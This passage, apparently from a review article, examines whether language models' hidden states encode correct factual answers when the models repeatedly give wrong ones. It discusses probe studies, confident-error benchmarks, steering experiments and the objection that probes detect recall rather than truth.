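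The probe scores "Volvo Buses" far above every other answer, but "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group" (0.080 to 0.065). Its highest score is below 0.5, so at the usual cut-off it would label all six answers false. K and K* measure only the order of the answers, which can be perfect even when every answer gets a low score.

### How the larger study worked

Gekhman and colleagues applied the same procedure to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using about 1,700 questions. The questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ask who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. They chose these four types of question because the answers are hard to guess and each question has one clear answer. "Where was this person born?" would be harder to grade, since a city and a country can both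 be right.

For each question, the researchers took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. They added the reference answer if it was not among these, which happened for 64% of questions on average. They used a larger model from a different family, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to label each answer as correct or incorrect. Simple string matching would have missed most of the correct answers, because models phrase them in many ways. One wrong label can flip K*, so the researchers checked 1,080 labels by hand. They estimate that 91% to 100% of the answers labelled correct were right, depending on the relation.

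Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe differently from Orgad and colleagues. To keep it from learning which questions are easy, they used 2,000 training questions that the model answers correctly when it decodes greedily. Each question supplied one right answer and one wrong answer, and they obtained the wrong one by sampling at temperature 2 until the model answered incorrectly. Difficulty was therefore the same for both labels, so the probe had to rely on differences between two answers to the same question. They also removed training questions that overlapped with the test facts.

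### How large the gap is

In all twelve combinations of model and relation, the probe achieved a higher average K than any of the three scores based on output probabilities, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, so if that score had a K of 0.5, the probe would have 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which puts Mistral close to 50%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training data, training methods or architecture may explain the differences between models, but they don't test this.

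These percentages compare the probe with P(True), the best output-based score in every case. Plain output probability would have been easier to beat, because a right answer that never appears in 1,000 samples nearly always has a low probability. Asking Llama to check an answer recovered most of what the probe found, so part of the knowledge it doesn't show when answering a question can be reached by asking in another way.

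The clearest evidence that a model can encode an answer it almost never gives comes from questions where all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. This happened in 56% of the questions. In 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the right answer, once it was added, above every wrong one. Under stricter conditions, including an output probability below 1% for the right answer, the figure was 7.2%.

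The 9% is a share of all questions. Among the questions for which the model never produced a right answer, the figure is about 16%. For the other 84% or so, at least one wrong answer ranked above the right one, so the experiment provides no evidence that the model fully knew the fact.

A probe with meaningless scores would sometimes put the right answer first by luck, and how often depends on the length of the list. Luck would very rarely do this on the marriage questions, where the researchers' counts work out to more than 200 different answers per question. But the Volvo question had only six answers, so a meaningless score would put the right one first one time in six. Stable errors tend to produce short lists, so luck could explain more of the successes on the questions that matter here.

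### What choosing by probe gains

Gekhman and colleagues also repeated the selection test with 1,000 samples per question. Averaged over the three models, greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions, majority voting on 22.0%, choosing the answer with the highest output probability on 22.3%, and choosing with the probe on 23.7%. The probe improved on greedy decoding by only 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%.

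Adding the correct answer whenever the samples lacked it raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. This isn't a usable method, because it requires knowing the answer in advance, but it shows how much of the potential gain is lost because the models never produce the correct answer.

The samples contained at least one right answer for 44.3% of questions. So when a right answer was available, the probe still missed it almost half the time. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these right answers were lucky guesses, which is likely with 1,000 attempts. Gemma improved least with the probe, from 22.7% to 23.7%, although it had the widest gap in K. This can happen because a probe can order many more pairs correctly without changing which answer comes first.

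### Probes that name the answer

Both studies use a probe to judge a finished answer. Other researchers train a probe to output the right answer from the hidden states of a model that is about to get it wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 74% of the trials where the model had output a wrong one. Chance was 2%, since there were about fifty candidates. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that a linear probe on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the right option on TruthfulQA more often than the model did.

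*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also recovered correct results from the hidden states behind wrong answers, but notes that a probe with access to the two numbers might have learned to do the sum itself. A small probe can't work out who made a bus this way, so factual questions are a cleaner test of what the model encodes.

### How much do the outputs already reveal?

Gekhman and colleagues count knowledge as hidden only if no score based on output probabilities can match the probe. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested how much this requirement rules out. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half the arguments were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time.

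A probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the model's own output scores did nearly as well. The score for "yes" always exceeded the score for "no", but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid, and the margin alone reached an AUROC of 0.89. Subtracting a constant from this margin, fitted on other argument structures, raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The hidden states and the output probabilities both contradicted the model's mistakes, which came mostly from a badly placed threshold. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC advantage over the margin shrank to less than 0.01.

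A misplaced threshold can't explain the 40% gap in K, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a threshold doesn't change. Recalling who married whom is also a different task from checking an argument whose premises are in the prompt. Still, the shrinking advantage is a reason to ask whether the gap Gekhman and colleagues found in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters persists in larger ones. They chose that size because scoring so many answers takes a lot of computation. Villuri and colleagues also dispute what probes detect in open-ended questions.

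### Newer reasoning models

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for probes in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They tested two models that reason before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions. Their probe read the hidden state after the reasoning and just before the final answer. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B, it had an AUROC of 0.95 across questions, but only 0.74 when they compared right and wrong answers to the same question. Over all four sets, the within-question AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.64 from counting how often each answer came up.

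The probe did about as well as majority voting at choosing among 32 sampled answers. On TriviaQA, the probe chose a correct answer for 77.8% of questions and majority voting did so for 77.1%, although 87.9% of questions had at least one correct answer among the samples. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the probe did slightly worse, with 45.8% against 49.2%. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly shows which questions the model can answer and gives little indication of which of its answers is right.

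In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence. They closely reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's early probe results on simple true and false statements, but found that such probes generalize poorly to answers that models generate themselves.

Xi and colleagues' results make it unlikely that a simple probe can fix many of a reasoning model's mistakes, but they leave open how often the model's hidden states contradict its stable errors. Their probe stops one step before the answer tokens, and Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in those tokens. It also learned from answers to many different questions, without the matched pairs that Gekhman and colleagues used to remove the effect of difficulty. Although the probe only tied with majority voting overall, it could have made large gains on stable errors and lost as much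 elsewhere. Xi and colleagues did not separate their questions by type of error, so their results don't rule this out. The probe for the base version of Mistral-7B, for example, did worse than majority voting overall but was right on 27% of the mostly incorrect questions, where majority voting is never right.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that run the text through the same layers several times, and read their hidden states early in the reasoning, before any answer appeared. Once the comparison accounted for question difficulty, the hidden states added little information about correctness across questions. But they still distinguished attempts that would succeed from attempts at the same question that would fail.

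It is also unclear whether the information is specific to the model that made the mistake. Tan and colleagues had found that a second model's hidden states were nearly as useful as the first's for spotting errors. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared classifiers trained on a model's own hidden states with classifiers trained on another model's. On factual questions where the models disagreed, using the model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5%, but in mathematics it gave none. So for facts, at least a small part of the signal seems specific to the model that gave the answer.

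### The largest models

Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of most leading commercial models, so nobody has publicly repeated these experiments on them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for a similar gap using only the models' answers. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question at temperature 1.

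In their terms, a model encodes a fact if it usually gets the fact right when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer. It knows the fact if it usually answers each of four questions correctly without the passage. Two of the questions follow the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

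By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95% to 98% of the facts, yet without a reasoning step they can't recall 25% to 33%. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but didn't directly know. Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote *Inside-Out*, suggest that the right prompt may often bring out knowledge that seems available only inside a model.

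This shows that larger models also fail to express facts they have stored. It doesn't show that GPT-5's hidden states rank the true answer first when it errs, because the study was done without access to them. The 25% to 33% are also not all stable errors. A model is counted as not knowing a fact if it falls short on just one of the four questions, and its wrong answers to that question may all be different.

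### How many stable errors are contradicted?

Neither Orgad and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues measured what share of all stable errors is contradicted. The 53% for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia covers only stable errors where the right answer came up at least once in thirty samples. The 16% from the larger study covers questions where the right answer never came up in 1,000 samples, whether the errors were stable or scattered. A question where the model gave one wrong name 950 times would count the same as one where it gave 300 different wrong names.

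The 16% is also based on K*, which requires the right answer to outrank every wrong answer in the pool. For an error to be contradicted, the right answer only has to outrank the one that the model keeps giving. The true share for such questions could therefore be higher, although lucky rankings in short lists inflate the estimate. To measure the share directly, researchers would need to collect a model's stable errors, pair each with the right answer, and score both with a probe trained on other facts.

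The closest attempt so far is by Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They asked eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions each from PopQA, which covers people, places and works of varying fame. They counted a question as a failure if the model's top choice was not the first token of the right answer. They then checked whether they could detect that correct token in the hidden states of earlier layers. To count as detected, it had to score higher than the first tokens of up to eight decoys, which were right answers to other questions of the same kind.

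With a trained probe, the right token passed this test in 27% to 31% of failures, depending on the model. The same kind of probe trained on randomly chosen "right" answers flagged 10% to 15% of failures, about the rate expected by chance with eight decoys. The hidden states therefore contain information about the right answer in some of the failures, but many of the cases that passed could be luck.

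These figures still aren't the missing share. Ruscio and Thompson looked at a single pass through the model, so they don't know which errors it would repeat. The right answer also had to beat decoys from other questions, which didn't necessarily include the wrong answer the model preferred. Ruscio and Thompson tried two other ways of reading the hidden states, one of which applies the model's own readout to the earlier layers. Each detected the right answer in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of failures, but often in different ones, and all three methods detected it in only 10% to 16% of failures.

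## Is there evidence that does not rely on a probe?

Behavioural evidence does not rely on a probe. If a model reliably gives the right answer when asked for a fact one way and a wrong answer when asked another way, it must have stored the fact in some form. Researchers can run this test on leading commercial models, most of which don't let outsiders train probes. It also avoids the doubt that always remains about what a probe has learned.

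### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can answer. They call these errors CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". A question has to pass three checks:

1. Under a plain prompt with three worked examples, the model answers correctly six times out of six, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5.
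2. The model's greedy answer is wrong when a different text comes before the question.
3. The model's certainty in the wrong answer exceeds a threshold.

They tried two such texts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test that they only need to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold

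T* = argminₜ ( Σᵢ 1[C(Hᵢ) > t] + Σⱼ 1[C(Fⱼ) < t] )

Here C is certainty, the Hᵢ are the wrong answers, the Fⱼ are the right ones, and 1[...] is 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule picks the threshold that leaves the fewest wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which raised the threshold and so made the test stricter.

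The model's certainty was above the threshold in between 10% and 40% of the errors. This range alone shows little more than that certainty is an imperfect guide to correctness, because the rule puts the threshold where it best separates right answers from wrong ones. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the threshold was a first-token probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of its errors on TriviaQA with the child's text were above it.

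The instruction-tuned version gives stronger evidence. In about 20% of its errors, the first token had a probability of 0.9 or more, and Simhi and colleagues found the same shift towards certainty in Llama and Gemma models. At temperature 1, a model would produce such a token in at least nine samples out of ten, which means many of these errors should recur with the same prompt.

Confident errors are also rare. The base model made 691 errors on about 19,600 questions that it could answer, and its confident errors affected roughly 0.7% of those questions. The instruction-tuned version made 1,338 errors on about 17,850 questions, and its errors at 0.9 or above affected roughly 1.5%. These estimates are low because the researchers discarded 10% to 45% of apparent errors to avoid counting correct answers that were worded unusually.

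Some of the answers counted as confident errors still seem to be right. The paper gives six examples, one per model. Four are clear mistakes, such as naming J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, with a probability of 0.99. But one model, asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, answered "species richness", which is the standard term, and the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another said Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is true of the 2018 remake. Six examples are too few to establish how often right answers were counted as errors, but they suggest that the true number of confident errors is lower than the count.

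### Do the same questions fail under both prompts?

If confident errors were just noise, the two prompts would produce them on mostly different questions. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap as a Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets of confident errors divided by the number in at least one. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, the overlap was 27.4%. Random subsets of the model's errors, of the same sizes, overlapped by 3.6%. If the two sets are equally large, about 43% of the confident errors under one prompt are also confident errors under the other, compared with about 7% by chance.

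A second comparison weakens this result. Equally large sets of the model's *least* certain errors overlapped by 17.9%, so much of the overlap may arise because a question that is hard or easy for the model under one prompt is also hard or easy under the other. The gap was wider for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, at 36.5% for the most certain errors and 14.4% for the least certain. The test also compares only questions, so it doesn't show that the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

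### Do the prompts invite mistakes?

The Alice and Bob text recommends guessing and describes Bob, who has to answer, as the weaker student. A model that continues this text might write what a weak student would write, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model can't recall the fact.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether role-play explains the errors by using several other kinds of prompt, including some that instruct the model to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. With the truthful prompts, the same model gave wrong answers to 11.9% of the Natural Questions items it could answer correctly, compared with 13.9% with the Alice and Bob prompt. On TriviaQA the figures were 5.3% and 6.2%. Role-play can therefore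 explain only a small part of the errors. Across all models and prompts, the error rate was between 3% and 14%, and 9% to 43% of those errors were confident.

The plain prompt had three worked examples and the others had only one, which may explain some of the errors. If the model barely gets a question right, it could easily get it wrong when the prompt changes. That explanation works less well for confident errors, where the model favors the wrong answer by a large margin.

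*HACK* also tested whether the model could still be led to the right answer when it made these mistakes. Using a technique called steering, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over right answers and over wrong ones, then added a multiple of the difference while the model was answering. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model could answer under the plain prompt, but only 5% to 7% on questions where all six plain-prompt answers had been wrong. Steering supplies no facts, so it can only bring out what the model has stored. This evidence isn't fully independent of probes, though, because the researchers used classifiers to decide which parts of the model to adjust.

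When a model fails to answer a question correctly in any of six attempts, Simhi and colleagues treat this as a gap in its knowledge. The question about the Welsh town would almost certainly fall into this group for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which answered it correctly only once in thirty attempts. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* would exclude it at the first check. Both studies thus show that a model can be confidently wrong about a fact it has stored, but only for errors that a particular prompt causes. They can't show whether the same is true of mistakes that a model makes however the question is asked.

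### How much probability goes to the right answer

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) used only next-token probabilities in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. They took short factual questions that models answer immediately, and added up the probability of every token that could begin a correct answer, since the same answer can be spelled in different ways. When asked about Saint Basil's Cathedral, a model gave 0.24 to "Saint", 0.12 to "St" and 0.13 to a token that begins another accepted name. These add up to 0.49, but the most likely single token was "Mos", at 0.31, so greedy decoding started a wrong answer. Azaria and Mitchell had proposed this mechanism in 2023.

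In nine instruction-tuned models, tokens that could begin the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of errors, with the highest share in the largest models. Most of these cases are weak evidence that the model knew the answer. In about 80% of them, the model chose a token that fits the right answer and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" where the answer was "Adam Smith". Because "Adam" is a common first name, choosing it is little evidence that the model could have named the economist. The remaining cases, where the model's first token was itself wrong, made up 3% of all errors in the smallest models, 6% in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 10% in a Llama model with 70 billion.

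Even these errors are often unstable. In the cathedral example, the right answer would appear in up to half of the samples at temperature 1, so repeating the question would quickly expose the mistake. But in the larger instruction-tuned models, the wrong token tended to have a bigger lead. Its average probability rose from 0.31 to 0.57 between the smallest and largest Qwen models, and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama, while in base models of the same sizes it stayed near 0.30. This agrees with Simhi and colleagues' findings on instruction tuning.

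In the errors Yeom and colleagues report, the right answer is sometimes a close second in the model's own output probabilities, which can be read without a classifier. These errors are not contradicted in the sense that Caerleon is, because the right answer's first token is not the most probable one.

### Facts that a model can complete but not recall

Calderon and colleagues' comparison of encoded and known facts does include the commercial models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, tests encoding in two ways. In one test the model continues the original Wikipedia passage, and in the other it answers a question added to the passage. The model also answers four questions without the passage, two wordings for each direction of the fact.

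A model's grade on a question q is its share of correct answers among eight attempts, leaving out the few that the grader could not call right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A fact counts as encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the passage, and as known if g(q) > 0.5 for all four without it. The results, in percent of facts, were as follows for some of the 13 models:

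| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only after reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

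Part of the gap between encoding and direct recall comes from the definitions, since encoding requires one success out of two and direct recall requires four out of four. If a model had an 85% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, and the results were independent, it would encode 98% of facts and directly recall only 52%. Real results are not independent, so the effect is smaller. The definitions also can't account for the whole gap, because GPT-5 still fails to directly recall 17% of the facts it has encoded when only the two questions in the original direction count.

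Recall also fails more often for obscure facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it has encoded, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. GPT-5 recalls 74% of its encoded facts when the question is reversed and 83% when it is asked in the original direction.

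Wording made no significant difference to a model's success across all facts in any of 104 comparisons. This can be consistent with the flipped answers that Simhi and colleagues found. If a change in wording makes a model get some facts wrong and about as many others right, individual answers change but the total stays about the same.

### What reasoning first does

It is surprising that reasoning first helps models recall so many more facts, because naming the place where a band first played doesn't take several steps of logic. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

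- Reasoning makes answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often by chance.
- The model works out the answer from other facts.
- The intermediate text helps the model find a fact that it has stored.

More varied answers would produce more questions with at least one right answer in eight, but fewer with nearly all eight right. Both numbers rose in the commercial models trained to reason, which rules out variety as the main cause. In the Gemma models, which were prompted to reason but not trained to, more questions had at least one right answer but fewer had nearly all eight right. Reasoning may therefore mostly add variety in these models.

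It is harder to rule out that the model infers the answer from other facts. If it did, reasoning should also help with facts that the model hasn't encoded, but it recovers less than 20% of those. However, a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Calderon and colleagues favour the third explanation because their questions need only a single fact. Reasoning also helps most where direct recall is weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points for obscure facts and by 11 for popular ones.

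If they are right, a large share of the errors a model makes when it answers immediately are about facts it has stored and can recall with more computation. Even with reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still fail on 11% to 12% of the facts, which they can complete when given the passage. Althoubi's results come mostly from other kinds of problem, but they suggest that the errors that remain after reasoning are more likely to repeat.

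WikiProfile can't confirm this, because it grades eight identical wrong answers the same as eight different ones. Comparing the wrong answers with each other would show how many failures are stable errors, and eight responses per question would be enough for a first estimate.

### Recall or recognition?

Calderon and colleagues think that hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on context. A model learns a fact from particular sentences, in a particular order. It recalls the fact when a question resembles those sentences, but may fail to when the question doesn't.

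In multiple-choice tests, the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce. When the right answer was among four options, reverse questions were no harder than the original ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

The main probe experiments also test recognition, because both Orgad and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues read the hidden state after the candidate answer was in the text. Mistral-7B-Instruct may therefore not have represented Blaenavon at all when it began to write Caerleon, and its hidden state may have marked Blaenavon as the better answer only in the one sample where it wrote the name. If so, the internal states don't disagree with the answer when the model gives it, and would disagree only if someone supplied the alternative.

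Two earlier results suggest that context-dependent recall isn't a complete explanation. Ruscio and Thompson detected the right answer in some models' hidden states before the text contained any answer, although luck could explain many of their cases. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked answers better than the models did when asked directly whether each answer was correct, so the hidden states contained information that the direct question didn't bring out. A direct test would take the errors that a model's internal states contradict and ask the model for the same facts with the original passage, in the reverse direction and after reasoning. If the errors mostly disappeared, context-dependent recall would be enough to explain them.

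### Confident errors in current models

The models in these studies are no longer the newest. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that the testing company launched in October 2026, shows how often more recent ones give wrong answers. It asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models may decline to answer. The company defines the hallucination rate as

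incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

A model's net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and is unaffected by refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale suggests, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 68% of all questions right and 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and mostly declines the rest. So Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but also makes over four times as many errors, because it rarely declines.

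Progress has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the best models scored just above 0, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. The new version is harder because the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the scores understate the improvement.

The benchmark doesn't report whether a model would repeat a wrong answer. But declining to answer when unsure should prevent errors that vary between attempts more effectively than errors that recur, because a model that gives the same answer nearly every time shows little sign of uncertainty. The few errors that a cautious model such as Gemini 4 Carbon still makes may therefore be disproportionately ones it would repeat.

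## Could the probes be reading something other than truth?

Researchers train probes on answers they have labelled right or wrong, and a probe can use anything in the hidden states that correlates with those labels. If right answers usually come from confident recall, a probe that detects confident recall will score well without detecting truth. It would fail on the errors that matter most here, those a model recalls confidently and repeats.

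### Recall instead of truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that probes mostly detect recall. In its main example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, and the association that helps a model write true sentences about them can also produce this false one. The paper calls this an associated hallucination. The model has no such association for an obscure person such as Brenda Johnston, and may write "Portland" just because it is a plausible city, which the paper calls an unassociated hallucination.

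To sort real errors this way, the researchers gave the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They then ran each prompt again while blocking attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, from the person's name. This prevented the model from using the name to predict the answer. They measured how much the output probabilities changed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

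JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), with M = (P + Q)/2

P is the set of token probabilities before blocking, and Q is the set after. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and ln 2, about 0.69, if P and Q have no token in common. A hallucination counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for the model's correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its hallucinations were associated.

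Earlier research had found that models recall facts in three steps. Early layers add information about the subject to the hidden states of its name, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token, and later layers extract the answer. The researchers disrupted each step and found that associated hallucinations depend on all three much as correct answers do, while unassociated ones depend on them far less. Of these results, only the one for attention follows from how they sorted the errors.

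Associated hallucinations are mostly about well-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. Among those with the most views, 52% were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 29% of the errors about popular people and 1% of those about obscure ones.

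The researchers then tested five ways of telling each type of error from correct answers. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
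| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama, the scores range from 0.48 to 0.69 on associated hallucinations and from 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. The lowest scores come from the two detectors that don't use the model's internals, and the three probes score 0.58 to 0.69 on associated hallucinations. Checking whether five sampled answers agree scored 0.62 on associated hallucinations and 0.84 on unassociated ones, which suggests models repeat associated hallucinations almost as consistently as correct answers.

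Training a model to refuse has the same problem. The researchers trained Llama to decline 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 others that it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, close to the 29.5% it declined among prompts it had answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on associated hallucinations instead, the refusal rate for new ones rose only to 33%.

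### How far the recall objection reaches

These results help explain why stable errors are hard to detect, but they don't show that hidden states contain no information about truth. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, and it came from a probe that read the last layer just before the model answered. Orgad and colleagues found stronger signals in the answer tokens, usually at middle or later layers. Tan and colleagues' probes, which read the text after the answer, reached 0.75 to 0.86 on stable errors.

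The sorting method also makes associated hallucinations look more like correct answers. The divergence is small when a model spreads its probability over many names whether or not it can use the person's name. It is large when the model puts nearly all its probability on one name and spreads it out only if the link to the person's name is blocked. The method therefore tends to select confident errors as associated hallucinations, and these are hard to distinguish from confident correct answers by answer probability.

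More importantly, the experiment compares answers to different questions rather than two answers to the same question. If a probe measured only how strongly the model associates an answer with the question, it should usually rank the model's most frequent answer first. For the Welsh town, the most frequent answer was Caerleon, but the probe ranked Blaenavon first.

A weaker version of the objection remains, which is that the probe may be detecting an association that happens to be true. Once "Blaenavon" is in the text, the hidden state may reflect a link between the town and World Heritage status that was too weak to produce the name. Such a probe would fail when the false answer is linked to the question just as strongly, as "Chicago" may be for Obama. Researchers could test this by giving a probe both the true and the false name for each associated hallucination. Until someone does, it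 is safer to assume that hidden states often share these errors than that they contradict them.

### Ruling out one answer

A probe might also pick the right answer without any information about that answer. Suppose the hidden states indicate only that Caerleon is wrong, so the probe gives Caerleon a score of 0.2 and every other town, right or wrong, 0.3. It would still pick Blaenavon, the right answer, because the thirty samples named only Caerleon and Blaenavon.

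This would still count as a contradicted error, but it would be misleading to say that the model encodes the correct answer. A user could learn from the hidden states not to trust "Caerleon", but not which town is correct.

Elimination becomes less useful as the number of answers grows. If a probe rules out one wrong answer and ranks the rest at random, it puts a single right answer first with probability

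1/(n − 1)

where n is the number of different answers. This is 1 for two answers but only 1/10 for eleven. Orgad and colleagues found that choosing by probe also brought large gains on questions with more than ten different answers, so their probe must do more than reject one favourite. These are scattered errors, however, and the probe may have less to go on when a model repeats one mistake.

The Volvo B58 question is a better test because Gekhman and colleagues ranked six candidate answers. The two right answers took the top two places. If the probe had put BMW last and ordered the other five at random, that would have happened only one time in ten. The probe also scored Stellantis below BMW, so BMW wasn't last.

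The probe's training is another reason to doubt that it simply penalises the answers the model tends to give. The right answers in its training data were ones the model usually gives and the wrong ones were unusual, so a probe that had learned to spot unusual answers would have favoured BMW over "Volvo Buses".

One ranking of six answers can't show how often this happens. Elimination can't explain the probe's successes on the longest lists of answers, but the lists tend to be short when the model keeps repeating the same mistake. A simple test would be to add plausible wrong answers to the short lists, such as other towns in southeast Wales, and check whether the probe still ranks the right answer first.

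The objection does not apply when there are only two possible answers, as on Winobias, because rejecting one is the same as choosing the other.

### Probes that fail on other tasks

A probe that detected truth in general should work on any kind of question. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training probes on each of ten datasets and applying them to the other nine. The datasets included trivia, arithmetic, common sense and film reviews. For each pair of datasets, they calculated max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), which also gives credit to a probe whose scores are reversed.

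Most of these values for Mistral-7B-Instruct were above 0.5, but they are weak evidence of a general truth signal because a score based only on the model's output probabilities did about as well. The transferred probes rarely beat that score, and when they did, it was mostly between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. The researchers conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

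Poor transfer to other tasks matters less for stable factual errors than it may seem. To rank Blaenavon above Caerleon, a probe trained on trivia only has to work on trivia, not recognise a correct film review rating. But poor transfer does mean we can't treat a probe's score as a general measure of what a model believes, and the probe may still rely on some peculiarity of the trivia questions.

Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes fail on negated sentences is more troubling, because "Paris is not in France" depends on the same fact as "Paris is in France". In reply, Bao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that the failure lies in the models, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B,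 succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

"Succeeded" means only an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar. The trend is still informative because all four types of probe the researchers tried followed it. They also gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the probes again on one topic. The AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes weren't finding the answers in the wording of the statements alone.

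Bao and colleagues then applied probes trained on simple statements to questions. On TriviaQA, 55.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers were right. One probe marked 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were right, so it accepted about 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. Information about truth therefore transfers from statements to questions, but the probe accepts so many wrong answers that it is poor evidence about any single answer.

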